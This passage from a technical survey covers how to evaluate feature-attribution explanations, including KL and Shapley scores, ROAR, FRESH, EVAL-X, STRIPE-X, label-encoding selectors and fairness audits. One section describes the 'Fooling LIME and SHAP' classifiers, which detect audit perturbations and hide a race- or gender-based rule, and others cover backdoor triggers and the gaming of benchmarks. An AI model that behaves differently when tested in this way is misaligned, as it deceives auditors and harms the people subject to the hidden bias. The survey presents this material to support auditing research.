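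The retina scores are low in absolute terms. The test set had equal numbers of the five grades of disease, so giving each grade a probability of 20% would score −1.609, better than FastSHAP and about the same as SHAP-KL. One likely reason is that 73.5% of the full dataset was normal, so a student given little of an image will tend to predict "normal".

REAL-X, which also considers all the classes, had the best score on the ECGs (−0.068), but Grad-CAM, a class-specific method, scored almost the same (−0.069). REAL-X also did worse than FastSHAP on the retina data and failed to train on the discharge summaries. Considering every class therefore doesn't ensure a better ranking in practice.

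### What a score for one class can answer

The clinical test favors features that reproduce the whole prediction, which the KL methods aim to find. Someone may instead want to know which features support a particular class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design a better molecule needs to know which parts raise the predicted probability of stopping growth, and can use the scores for that class for every molecule.

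SHAP-KL would rank "not" above "good" in the review "not good", but unlike the class-specific score of −0.45, its score for "not" would not show whether the word made the review more positive or more negative.

Class-specific scores also include evidence against the class, but keeping only the highest scores removes it. In the first row of the class A example, x₁ has a score of 0.025 and x₂ has −0.225. Ranking the features by absolute score would put x₂ first and give the correct probability of 0.50. For every input in that example, this ranking is as accurate as SHAP-KL's.

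With two classes, one set of scores shows the evidence for both as long as it includes the negative scores, because a feature that raises one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. The five grades of eye disease would need five sets of scores, and Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath doubt that readers could combine them. A single ranking that covers all the classes is safer for a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the highlights come from scores for one class, their label should name the class and say that they leave out the evidence against it.

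## Testing whether the explanations are good

### Recovering features that the evaluator planted

Results are easiest to interpret on synthetic data, where the evaluator wrote the rule for the labels and so knows which features are relevant. The evaluator can then measure what share of the relevant features a method finds and what share of its selections are irrelevant. Both measures are necessary because a method that always selects every feature finds all the relevant ones. When the rule in the standard synthetic benchmark switches between the squares and the non-linear sum, five of the 11 features matter for each input, so 55% of the selections made by such a method would be irrelevant.

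A good result shows that the method can find a short explanation when one exists. But an average can hide a serious omission. On the same rule, a method that never selects the switch feature can still find 80% of the relevant features with no false selections, which is why Jethani and colleagues report the switch feature separately. Evaluators can also use their knowledge of the answer when choosing settings, as Chen and colleagues did when they gave L2X the true number of relevant features.

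Tables with 11 independent columns are much simpler than photographs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) gets known answers for images by planting a trigger, a pattern that makes the model output a chosen class. The evaluator then replaces the pixels highlighted by the explanation with those of the clean image. If the explanation found the trigger, this should undo the trigger's effect. The clean pixels carry no information about the chosen class, so the shape of the replaced area reveals very little. But a trigger is an unusually simple cause, so a method that finds one may still miss a combination of ordinary features.

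### Running the teacher on the selected features

Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation, so *post-hoc accuracy* uses the teacher's own predictions as the reference. The evaluator keeps the selected features, sets the others to zero, reruns the teacher and counts how often the classification stays the same. With only the ten words L2X selected, the teacher's classification stayed the same for 90.8% of film reviews. The teacher never trained on the selector's masks, so it cannot have learned to infer the class from which features were kept.

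The teacher's response to hidden pixels, which are set to zero, can still distort the result. In images of 3s and 8s, hidden pixels look like blank background. Suppose the teacher classifies a blank image as a 3. A selector could then get a perfect score by hiding everything in each 3 and showing a few strokes in each 8, even though it gives no explanation for the 3s. An evaluator can catch this by scoring empty selections and random selections of the same size, separately for each class.

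For text, the ERASER benchmark uses two related measures based on f(ŷ | ·), the probability that the teacher gives to the class it originally predicted:

sufficiency = f(ŷ | selected words) − f(ŷ | full text)

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | full text) − f(ŷ | remaining words)

Higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and their sum cannot exceed 1. (ERASER defines sufficiency with the opposite sign.) If the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a full review and 0.4 for the words left after removing the explanation, the comprehensiveness is 0.3.

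Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, inflated both measures without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete review, a set of selected words or the remainder left after removing those words. Their program passed complete reviews to the original model, so predictions on real reviews stayed the same. It gave the predicted class a probability of 1 for selected words and 0 for remainders. On film reviews, the sum of the two measures rose from 0.37 to 0.82 for LIME. For randomly chosen words it rose from −0.05 to 0.77, far above LIME's score on the original model.

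Such a model would have to be built deliberately, but an ordinary teacher model's outputs on partial inputs are arbitrary too. The scores depend entirely on these outputs, even though the model would never receive partial inputs in use.

### Adding and removing features in order

Importance scores rank the features, so an evaluator can test the top one, the top two, and so on. A *deletion curve* shows the teacher's probability for its original class as the evaluator removes features one by one, starting with the highest ranked. An *inclusion* or *insertion curve* shows the same probability as the evaluator starts with no features and adds them in the same order. Most papers report the average height of each curve, also called the area under the curve or AUC.

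In the earlier example, the teacher gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "not good", 0.05 for "good" alone, and 0.5 for "not" alone or for no words. Removing "not" first gives 0.05 and then 0.5, an average of 0.275. Removing "good" first gives 0.5 both times. Lower is better for deletion, so ranking "not" first scores better. It also scores better on inclusion, where higher is better, with 0.725 compared to 0.5.

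Good curves show that the top-ranked features affect the output more than the others. But the score averages over explanations of every length, so one ranking can score higher than another overall and still be worse on the top two or three features that a person would read.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion AUC by how quickly the model becomes uncertain, rather than how far one class's probability falls. Removing "not" turns a confident "negative" into an equally confident "positive", so the model's uncertainty stays the same. Under this definition, the ranking with "good" on top would therefore score better, the opposite of the result above.

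*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the curves also rely on inputs unfamiliar to the model. Using a student or an evaluator model avoids this problem, but the curves then describe that model's behaviour rather than the original model's.

### Retraining without the important features

Another way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is to train a new one on the altered inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The paper's experiments used five training runs for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. In its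 test on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, when the removals reached the informative ones.

A fall in accuracy shows that the removed features carried information about the label that the rest could not replace. If accuracy holds steady, the features may have been useless or redundant. The paper notes that with fully redundant features, accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. For example, if two sentences in a prompt both give the date of a meeting, removing one doesn't lower the new model's accuracy, even if the teacher relied on that sentence.

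The new classifier can also use the positions of the removed features as clues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* showed that this leaked information can change the score drastically. The leak keeps accuracy high after removal, which makes an explanation look worse in ROAR but better in the reverse test, which keeps only the top features and retrains.

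That paper's remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps by interpolating between pixels and adding noise, so that a model can no longer detect where the gaps were. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this works only for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD results for three image classifiers, to guard against leaks in the ordinary insertion and deletion tests.

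*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry explanations, even though blurring a map reveals nothing new about the classifier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had earlier reported that two methods with smooth maps slightly outscored its own, and that smoothing its maps closed the gap. That paper ran ROAR only on the small CIFAR-10 images, because ROAR requires a new round of training for every method at every step.

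### Training a model on the selection alone

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduced FRESH, which works with text. A scoring method, such as one based on attention or gradients, picks a snippet from each document. A separate model then learns to predict the label from the snippets alone. The paper calls the result faithful by construction because the predictor could use no other text.

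Puli and colleagues describe FRESH differently, as a test that deletes the selected features and predicts from the rest. This version is like ROAR, except that the deleted features leave no visible gaps. The two versions of FRESH measure nearly opposite things, so a FRESH score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

In the original version, high accuracy shows that the new predictor can do the task from snippets, but not why the older model, which supplied the importance scores, made its own predictions. The extractor reads the whole document, so its choice of snippet can reveal the label. Hsia and colleagues imagine an extractor that outputs a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. A predictor trained on those snippets would always be right. FRESH trains its two parts separately, which removes the incentive for such a code, but it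 can't detect one.

### Scoring with an independent evaluator

EVAL-X, the evaluator model that exposed L2X's one-pixel code, can score a selection in several ways. Jethani and colleagues report its accuracy and AUROC, while Puli and colleagues use the average log-probability

E[ log p(y | x_S) ]

A high score from EVAL-X shows that the values of the selected features predict the label, even if the selector and its student share a code. A low score can mean that the features are uninformative or that EVAL-X predicts poorly from so few features.

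Errors in EVAL-X can also raise a score. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and two other features are noise. Suppose a badly trained EVAL-X always outputs 1 when it sees only the first noise feature and 0 when it sees only the second. A selector can then get a perfect score by showing EVAL-X whichever noise feature produces the right answer.

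### Weak and strong detection of encoding

Puli and colleagues define two standards for an evaluation. An evaluation *weakly detects* encoding if no explanation with the best possible score encodes. It *strongly detects* encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every explanation that does. An evaluation that fails the weak standard also fails the strong one, because some encoding explanation has the best possible score and nothing can score above it.

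The table below compares the tests on the three-bit rule, in which c decides whether the label usually copies a or b. Scores are average log-probabilities in nats (natural-log units). Higher is better in every column except ROAR, where lower is better because the new model predicts from the hidden bits.

| Bits shown | Encodes? | ROAR | FRESH, original version | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
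| The copied bit and c | No | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| The copied bit only | Yes | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| Always a | No | −0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always c | No | −0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The proof that ROAR fails the weak standard uses the third row. Removing the copied bit leaves the new model with c and the other bit, which is b when c is 1 and a when c is 0. The label doesn't depend on that other bit, and c doesn't predict the label either, so the model can do no better than guessing. This is the best result an explanation can achieve in ROAR. The same argument applies to FRESH as Puli and colleagues describe it.

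The original FRESH fails for another reason. The visible bit matches the label 90% of the time, whichever bit it is, so a model trained on these selections predicts as well as one given the full input.

EVAL-X passes the weak standard. An explanation's shortfall from the best possible score is the average of

KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

which is zero only if the visible values give the same probabilities as the full input. Now take all the inputs that share the visible values x_S and for which the selector chose S. If the shortfall is zero, the label has the distribution p(y | x_S) for every one of them, and therefore also for the group as a whole. Knowing that the selector chose S then adds nothing to the prediction, so the explanation does not encode.

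This protects the user only if the explanation can be long enough to reach the best score, which here takes two bits. If the user allows only one, the encoding selection scores −0.441, compared with −0.611 for always showing a and −0.693 for always showing c. Puli and colleagues prove that no single-bit explanation scores higher, and every one that ties with it also encodes. An evaluator who picks the best one-bit explanation by EVAL-X will pick one that encodes, so EVAL-X fails the strong standard.

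The strong standard involves a value judgement. It ranks always showing c, which predicts nothing by itself, above a selection that at least shows the bit copied to produce the label. An auditor looking for hidden causes might accept that ranking, but a user who already knows c would not.

### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues built STRIPE-X to meet the strong standard. It subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

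STRIPE-X = E[ log p(y | x_S) ] − α E[ I(E_S ; y | x_S) ]

E_S is 1 if the selector chooses S and 0 otherwise. I is the mutual information between this choice and the label, given the visible values. By the definition of encoding, the penalty is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode.

The proof uses two bounds based on the label's entropy, H(y), which measures how uncertain the label is when the input is unknown. An explanation that does not encode receives no penalty, and its EVAL-X score is at least −H(y), the score for predicting from the overall label frequencies. An encoding explanation has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(y | x), the score for the full input. The difference between these bounds is I(y ; x), the information that the full input carries about the label. If α is larger than I(y ; x) divided by the encoding explanation's average penalty, that explanation's penalized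 score falls below −H(y). Any explanation with a penalized score below −H(y) therefore encodes, provided the estimates are accurate. For two equally common classes, this threshold is −0.693.

For the three-bit rule, the penalty depends on how much the label reveals about the selector's choice. For an input with a = 1, the value shown in the explanation, the selector has a 0.5 probability of choosing a. This probability rises to 0.64 if the label is 1 and falls to 0.17 if it is 0. Averaged over the labels, this amounts to 0.102 nats of information about the choice. With α at 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, the encoding selection's score falls from −0.441 to −2.48. The other four selections keep their EVAL-X scores.

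The proof applies here if α is above 3.6. But when a selector encodes for only a few inputs, its penalty is tiny and the proof requires a much larger α, so no single value is certain to work for every problem.

### How STRIPE-X performs in practice

STRIPE-X needs two kinds of trained model, EVAL-X and a classifier that predicts from the visible values whether the selector would choose S. The classifier makes this prediction once with the label and once without it, and the penalty is the average divergence between the two predictions. The classifier has to learn how one particular selector chooses, so each new explanation method needs its own classifier. A generative model that fills in the hidden features can replace the classifier, but it is also hard to train.

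Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches. The colour of the upper-left patch determined whether the label, cat or dog, came from the upper-right or lower-right animal. Higher is better in every column of this table, including ROAR, which is the new model's loss.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
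| Always the lower-right patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the three encoding selections the same score as the ideal explanation, and EVAL-X ranked those two above the fixed patch. Only STRIPE-X scored all three encoding selections below −0.69 and both non-encoding selections above it.

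The margin for marginal encoding was small, probably because of estimation error. If both colours and both animals are equally common, the exact penalty for that selection is 0.216 nats, so an α of 20 should lower the score by more than 4. The measured drop was 0.46, so the estimated penalty was only about a tenth of the true one. With α at 10, the selection would have scored about −0.64 and passed. But raising α also magnifies errors in the penalty for explanations that don't encode. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated the selections they already knew were encoding from those they knew were not.

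When limited to one feature or one patch, REAL-X fell below the threshold in both the synthetic and the image tests. Its selections matched the marginal encoding for at least 80% of the synthetic inputs and for every image. This fits the three-bit example, where REAL-X's best one-bit selection also encodes.

The last test scored explanations from Llama 3, which often left out the sentence about reversing the adjectives. Its five most common selections had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, and this low score led the researchers to discover the omission. The reviews followed only two templates, which made the patterns in the selector's choices easy to learn. Estimating the penalty on free-form text would be much harder.

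### Tuning explanations to the test

Hsia and colleagues attacked EVAL-X with simple word statistics. For each word in the training reviews, they calculated how much more often it appeared in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other. To explain a prediction, they used only the model's predicted label and listed the words in the review that most favoured it. They counted a method as detected if its EVAL-X accuracy was more than 10% below the model's accuracy of 92.5%.

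| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The selections passed at ten words and above, narrowly at ten and clearly at twenty. The figure at ten words had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across five evaluator models, so the selections might have failed with some of them.

This is consistent with the proof about weak detection, because words that appear mostly in positive reviews do predict that a review is positive, and EVAL-X measures how well words predict the label. But any two classifiers that gave the same labels would receive the same explanations and the same scores, however differently they worked.

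A more direct attack, for someone with access to EVAL-X, is to search a review for any single word that makes EVAL-X output the wanted class. EVAL-X's accuracy then matches the model's. To attack it without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same data and used their votes to select words. These selections passed the accuracy check when they contained at least 50 words.

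They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. They reject the objection that gaming a test is unfair, arguing that a benchmark is sound only if serious efforts to raise the score also bring real progress, as they did for image recognition on ImageNet.

A score is most informative about methods that nobody tuned to it. REAL-X trains its selector against a student built in the same way as EVAL-X, so its high EVAL-X scores partly confirm that the training worked. STRIPE-X would have the same weakness if developers trained selectors to optimise it, as Puli and colleagues suggest. Training would then favour codes that the penalty's classifier fails to recognise. Using new evaluator models with a different architecture makes this harder, as does keeping one test out of development altogether.

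### Asking people

People can judge explanations in several ways. The radiologists who compared REAL-X with other methods ranked selections by whether they allowed a diagnosis. In the FRESH paper, people rated how readable the snippets were and classified documents from the snippets alone. Good results show that the explanations are plausible and contain evidence people recognise, but they cannot show that the explanations are faithful, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

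Some papers automate this kind of judgement. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the object's outline and counts that overlap as further evidence of faithfulness. But if a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation would score badly.

Measuring whether explanations improve decisions is more useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five tabular risk datasets, some with explanations and some without. The table shows four of the eight versions. Its last three columns are odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity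 is relative to the average explanation.

| How missing features are filled in | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Drawn to fit the visible features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Drawn from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

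The versions with the best deletion and insertion scores were among the least clear to the analysts. Across all cases, none of the standard measures predicted higher clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. The version that raised it most filled in the withheld features with values that fit the visible ones, which corresponds to the conditional average that a student estimates. The researchers warn that this could encourage people to trust a model too much.

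The study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm to accuracy, because each ratio has a standard error of around 0.2. The explanations also came from networks trained to approximate Shapley values. For the version that fits the visible features, the network's top feature matched that of the reference calculation only 63% of the time, so some of the analysts saw a poor approximation. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, the fraud-detection company whose analysts took part. They caution that results may differ for images and text.

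### Comparing with a randomised model

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation methods need a similar control, since several produce plausible results even for networks with random weights.

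They propose applying the same method to B randomised copies of the model and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. A stricter level such as 0.01 needs at least 99.

The experiments used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layers with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than their random-weight counterparts.

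Méloux and colleagues did not test feature selections, for which the choice of score needs care. An untrained classifier may put nearly every input in the same class, in which case any selection reproduces its output and post-hoc accuracy is close to 100%. It is safer to measure the improvement over random selections of the same size. An evaluator can also take the selections made for a randomised teacher and score them on the real one. If they do as well as the real teacher's selections, the method is probably picking out features that stand out in the data, regardless of how the model uses them.

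Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a very low bar. The test also takes a lot of compute for the methods in this field, because each randomised teacher needs its own student and selector.

### A short protocol

1. Plant a rule with a switch feature in the real data and train a teacher on it. Report how often the explanations show the switch feature separately from the overall average.
2. Run the real teacher on the selected features with at least two ways of filling in the rest. Compare the results with those for empty selections, random selections of the same size and words or pixels chosen from label statistics alone.
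3. Train an evaluator model on the teacher's outputs, using random masks that include many as small as the explanations. If the selector's own student predicts much better than the evaluator from the same selections, suspect encoding.
4. Build a selection that encodes on purpose and check that the estimated STRIPE-X penalty catches it. Only then use the penalty on the real explanations.
5. Repeat the tests that matter most with a randomised teacher.
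6. If people will act on the explanations, measure their decisions with and without them, and record accuracy as well as confidence.
7. Choose one of these tests before development starts, and don't run it until every setting is final.

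## When the student describes the data and not the teacher

Suppose a teacher's input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher outputs x₁ regardless of x₂. In the data, the two features are equal in 90% of examples.

A well-trained student that sees only x₂ = 1 outputs 0.9, because x₁ is also 1 for 90% of such inputs. This is the conditional average, which the training objective rewards. When both features are 1, the student outputs 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with x₁ visible, 0.9 with x₂ visible and 1 with both. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

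x₁: ½ × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.30

x₂: ½ × (0.4 + 0) = 0.20

So x₂ gets two fifths of the credit for an output it cannot change. There is no selector here, so encoding is not the cause. More training would not help, because the student is already exact.

The alternative is to run the teacher and draw the withheld feature independently of the visible one. Showing x₂ = 1 then leaves the average output at 0.5, and the scores become 0.50 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These scores are called *interventional* or marginal, and the student's are called *conditional* or observational.

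The table shows both kinds of score for three possible teachers when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

| Teacher's output | Conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ | Interventional scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0 and 0.50 |

### Which scores are right

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for interventional scores. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and ask what the output would be if someone set an input to a particular value. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values in the program. Changing the age on a form doesn't make anyone older, so the other entries stay the same. The withheld inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, whatever the values of the visible ones.

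Janzing and colleagues use the same example with features that always agree. The conditional score for x₂ is then 0.25 when both features are 1, even though the teacher ignores x₂, so a nonzero score does not show that the teacher depends on the feature. KernelSHAP's software already drew withheld features independently of the known ones, as an approximation to the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent sampling is the correct method and that it was a mistake to try to approximate the conditional average more closely. By this argument, a student trained on masked inputs estimates the conditional average more accurately, but that average is the wrong quantity to calculate.

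Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional scores came much closer to that figure, but for a linear model the two are equal by definition.

Frye and colleagues defend conditional scores. If x₁ and x₂ always agreed, the three teachers in the table would give the same output for every real input, so their conditional scores would also be identical. Their interventional scores would still differ, but only because the teachers give different outputs for combinations that never occur, where a neural network's output may be arbitrary.

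Frye and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features in the drug data from the earlier comparison, then calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features. Frye and colleagues count this in favor of conditional scores, because it ties the scores to how well each feature predicts the outcome. It also supports the opposing view, because any other accurate model of the same data would have received much the same scores.

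*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between conditional and interventional scores depends on the question. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, and replaced as many as ten of the top features with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In the two-feature example, an applicant who changed x₂ because of its conditional score of 0.20 would gain nothing.

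A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology, and a model is only a means of doing that. In one experiment, researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they spread credit across each group. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers used a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

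This position seems the most sensible, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues add that most uses of explanation concern the model itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) instead argues that both choices cause serious problems, because conditional scores need an extra model of how the features are related and interventional scores require running the teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

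Reporting both scores avoids some of the confusion. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each score into one part due to the model and another due to dependence between features. In the example, subtracting one score from the other shows that all of x₂'s 0.20 comes from dependence, while x₁'s 0.30 is 0.50 from the model minus 0.20 from dependence. Developers should also check which kind of score their software calculates. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to interventional scores, so their results will differ from a student's even when both are accurate.

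### Auditing for a protected attribute

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant who works full time (x₁) and nobody else. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex (x₂).

Janzing and colleagues would give sex a score of 0, because changing that entry on the form never changes the decision, whereas Frye and colleagues would give it 0.20, because knowing an applicant's sex helps predict the decision. The model approves 90% of one sex and 10% of the other, and an auditor who saw only a score of 0 would miss that difference.

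Frye and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues describe this as hiding a dependence on sex. Another description is that the network stopped responding to the entry for sex and got the same information from other columns. Both descriptions fit the results, and an auditor might need to report both.

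A feature can have a conditional score even if the model never receives it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it had a substantial conditional score, although the model did not use it. They suggest using such scores to detect indirect reliance on an attribute that a developer has left out, but note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also do this. Comparing approval rates by sex would be enough for the lender above.

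Conditional scores are a poor test of whether the model uses the attribute. In the table, x₂'s conditional score is 0.20 when the teacher ignores x₂ and 0.30 when the teacher uses only x₂, so an auditor with only that score could easily confuse the two cases.

A better test is to reveal the protected attribute to the student last and check whether its output changes. If the teacher ignores sex, revealing it after all the other features cannot change an exact student's output, so any change shows that the teacher uses it. No change is weaker evidence that the teacher ignores sex, because the other features may already reveal it.

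The auditor can then look at real records in which x₁ and x₂ disagree. About 100 of 1,000 applicants should have such records, and the decision will follow x₁ in every one. If no such records exist, the auditor's only option is to change the entry for sex and rerun the teacher. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculated both kinds of Shapley value in its audits of four prediction tasks based on US census data, which is a sensible precaution.

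### A model that behaves differently when tested

Rerunning the teacher on altered records works only if the teacher treats them like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that treat the two differently. Each classifier included a detector trained to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes. It applied a biased rule that used only race or gender to records that looked real, and a harmless rule that used an unrelated feature to the rest.

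The table shows how often the race or gender feature was no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the classifier still made the same decision as the biased rule on real records outside its training data.

| Dataset | Lost first place in LIME | Same decisions, LIME version | Lost first place in SHAP | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
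| Communities and Crime (race) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit (gender) | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The classifiers built to fool SHAP misclassified many real records as altered ones, so they failed to make between 9% and 25% of the biased decisions. When the harmless rule combined two unrelated features, SHAP stopped ranking race first for only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

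This attack would not work against a student trained on natural data, because the student's targets are the teacher's outputs on complete, real records, where the biased rule applies. The harmless rule affects the student's training only when the detector misclassifies a record.

But if x₂ is race and the biased rule outputs x₂, the student's score for race would be only 0.10 higher than for an unbiased model that used x₁. A table of real decisions by race would show the bias more clearly. For the LIME versions of the COMPAS classifier, race alone predicts every decision. Comparing the student's explanations with LIME's would also expose the deception, since race would matter a great deal in the student's and hardly at all in LIME's.

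The student would miss any behavior that real records do not trigger. For example, a developer could build a lending model that approves every application for exactly $7,777.77. If the data contains no such application, the student cannot learn the rule. Finding it requires running the teacher on unusual inputs, which LIME and SHAP do, though they would try that amount only by chance. An auditor can use outputs recorded during the teacher's ordinary use, so the teacher has no chance to behave differently during an audit.

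### When the student is wrong

So far the student has been exact, but a real student's errors can be mistaken for facts about the teacher. Suppose the student outputs 0.94 instead of 1 when only x₁ = 1 is visible and is right otherwise. The scores become 0.27 and 0.23. The teacher doesn't read x₂, but revealing x₂ last now raises the student's output by 0.06, as if the teacher did. To check, one can change x₂ in a few real records and rerun the teacher, whose output will stay the same.

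A student may also learn less about its teacher than the student's accuracy suggests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained students with the same architecture and initial weights as their teacher, so each could in principle have copied it exactly. On a dataset of small photographs, students trained mainly on the teacher's outputs disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for control networks trained only on the true labels.

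The likely reason is that the teacher had classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with great confidence. Its outputs on those images were almost the same as the labels, so they contained little information about this teacher in particular. A teacher trained on distorted copies of the images fitted its training data less closely, and its students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the controls. Much of the extra agreement was on images that the teacher got wrong.

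These students saw complete images, and training on masked ones might change the figures. It still makes sense to train a student on inputs the teacher did not train on, where the teacher's mistakes are visible. A second student trained on true labels is a useful control. If it matches the teacher's outputs on new inputs as well as the first student does, the first student's explanations may describe only the data.

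A student that agrees well with its teacher on average can still fail in other ways. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that simple models could closely match a neural network's predictions without reproducing what made the network more accurate than simpler models. Several of them predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Testing the student separately on inputs where the teacher and a simple model disagree would reveal this failure.

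The same problem affects students fitted to a single prediction. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple models around each of 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighborhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so they barely affected the average. Burger therefore recommends measuring the error near the point as well as over the neighborhood.

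### When equally accurate students disagree

The student that outputs 0.94 for x₁ alone makes one error of 0.06. Another student could make an error of the same size by outputting 0.84 instead of 0.90 for x₂ alone. The two have the same average error if training shows each feature alone equally often. But the first gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.27 and 0.23, and the second gives them 0.33 and 0.17. A user who saw only one pair of scores could not tell how much the other differed.

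Two exact students of the same teacher would agree, so if two students disagree, at least one of them has errors. One can check for this by training several students with different random starting weights, and preferably different architectures, and reporting the range of scores. Agreement is weaker evidence that the students are accurate, since they may all predict poorly from masks that were rare in training.

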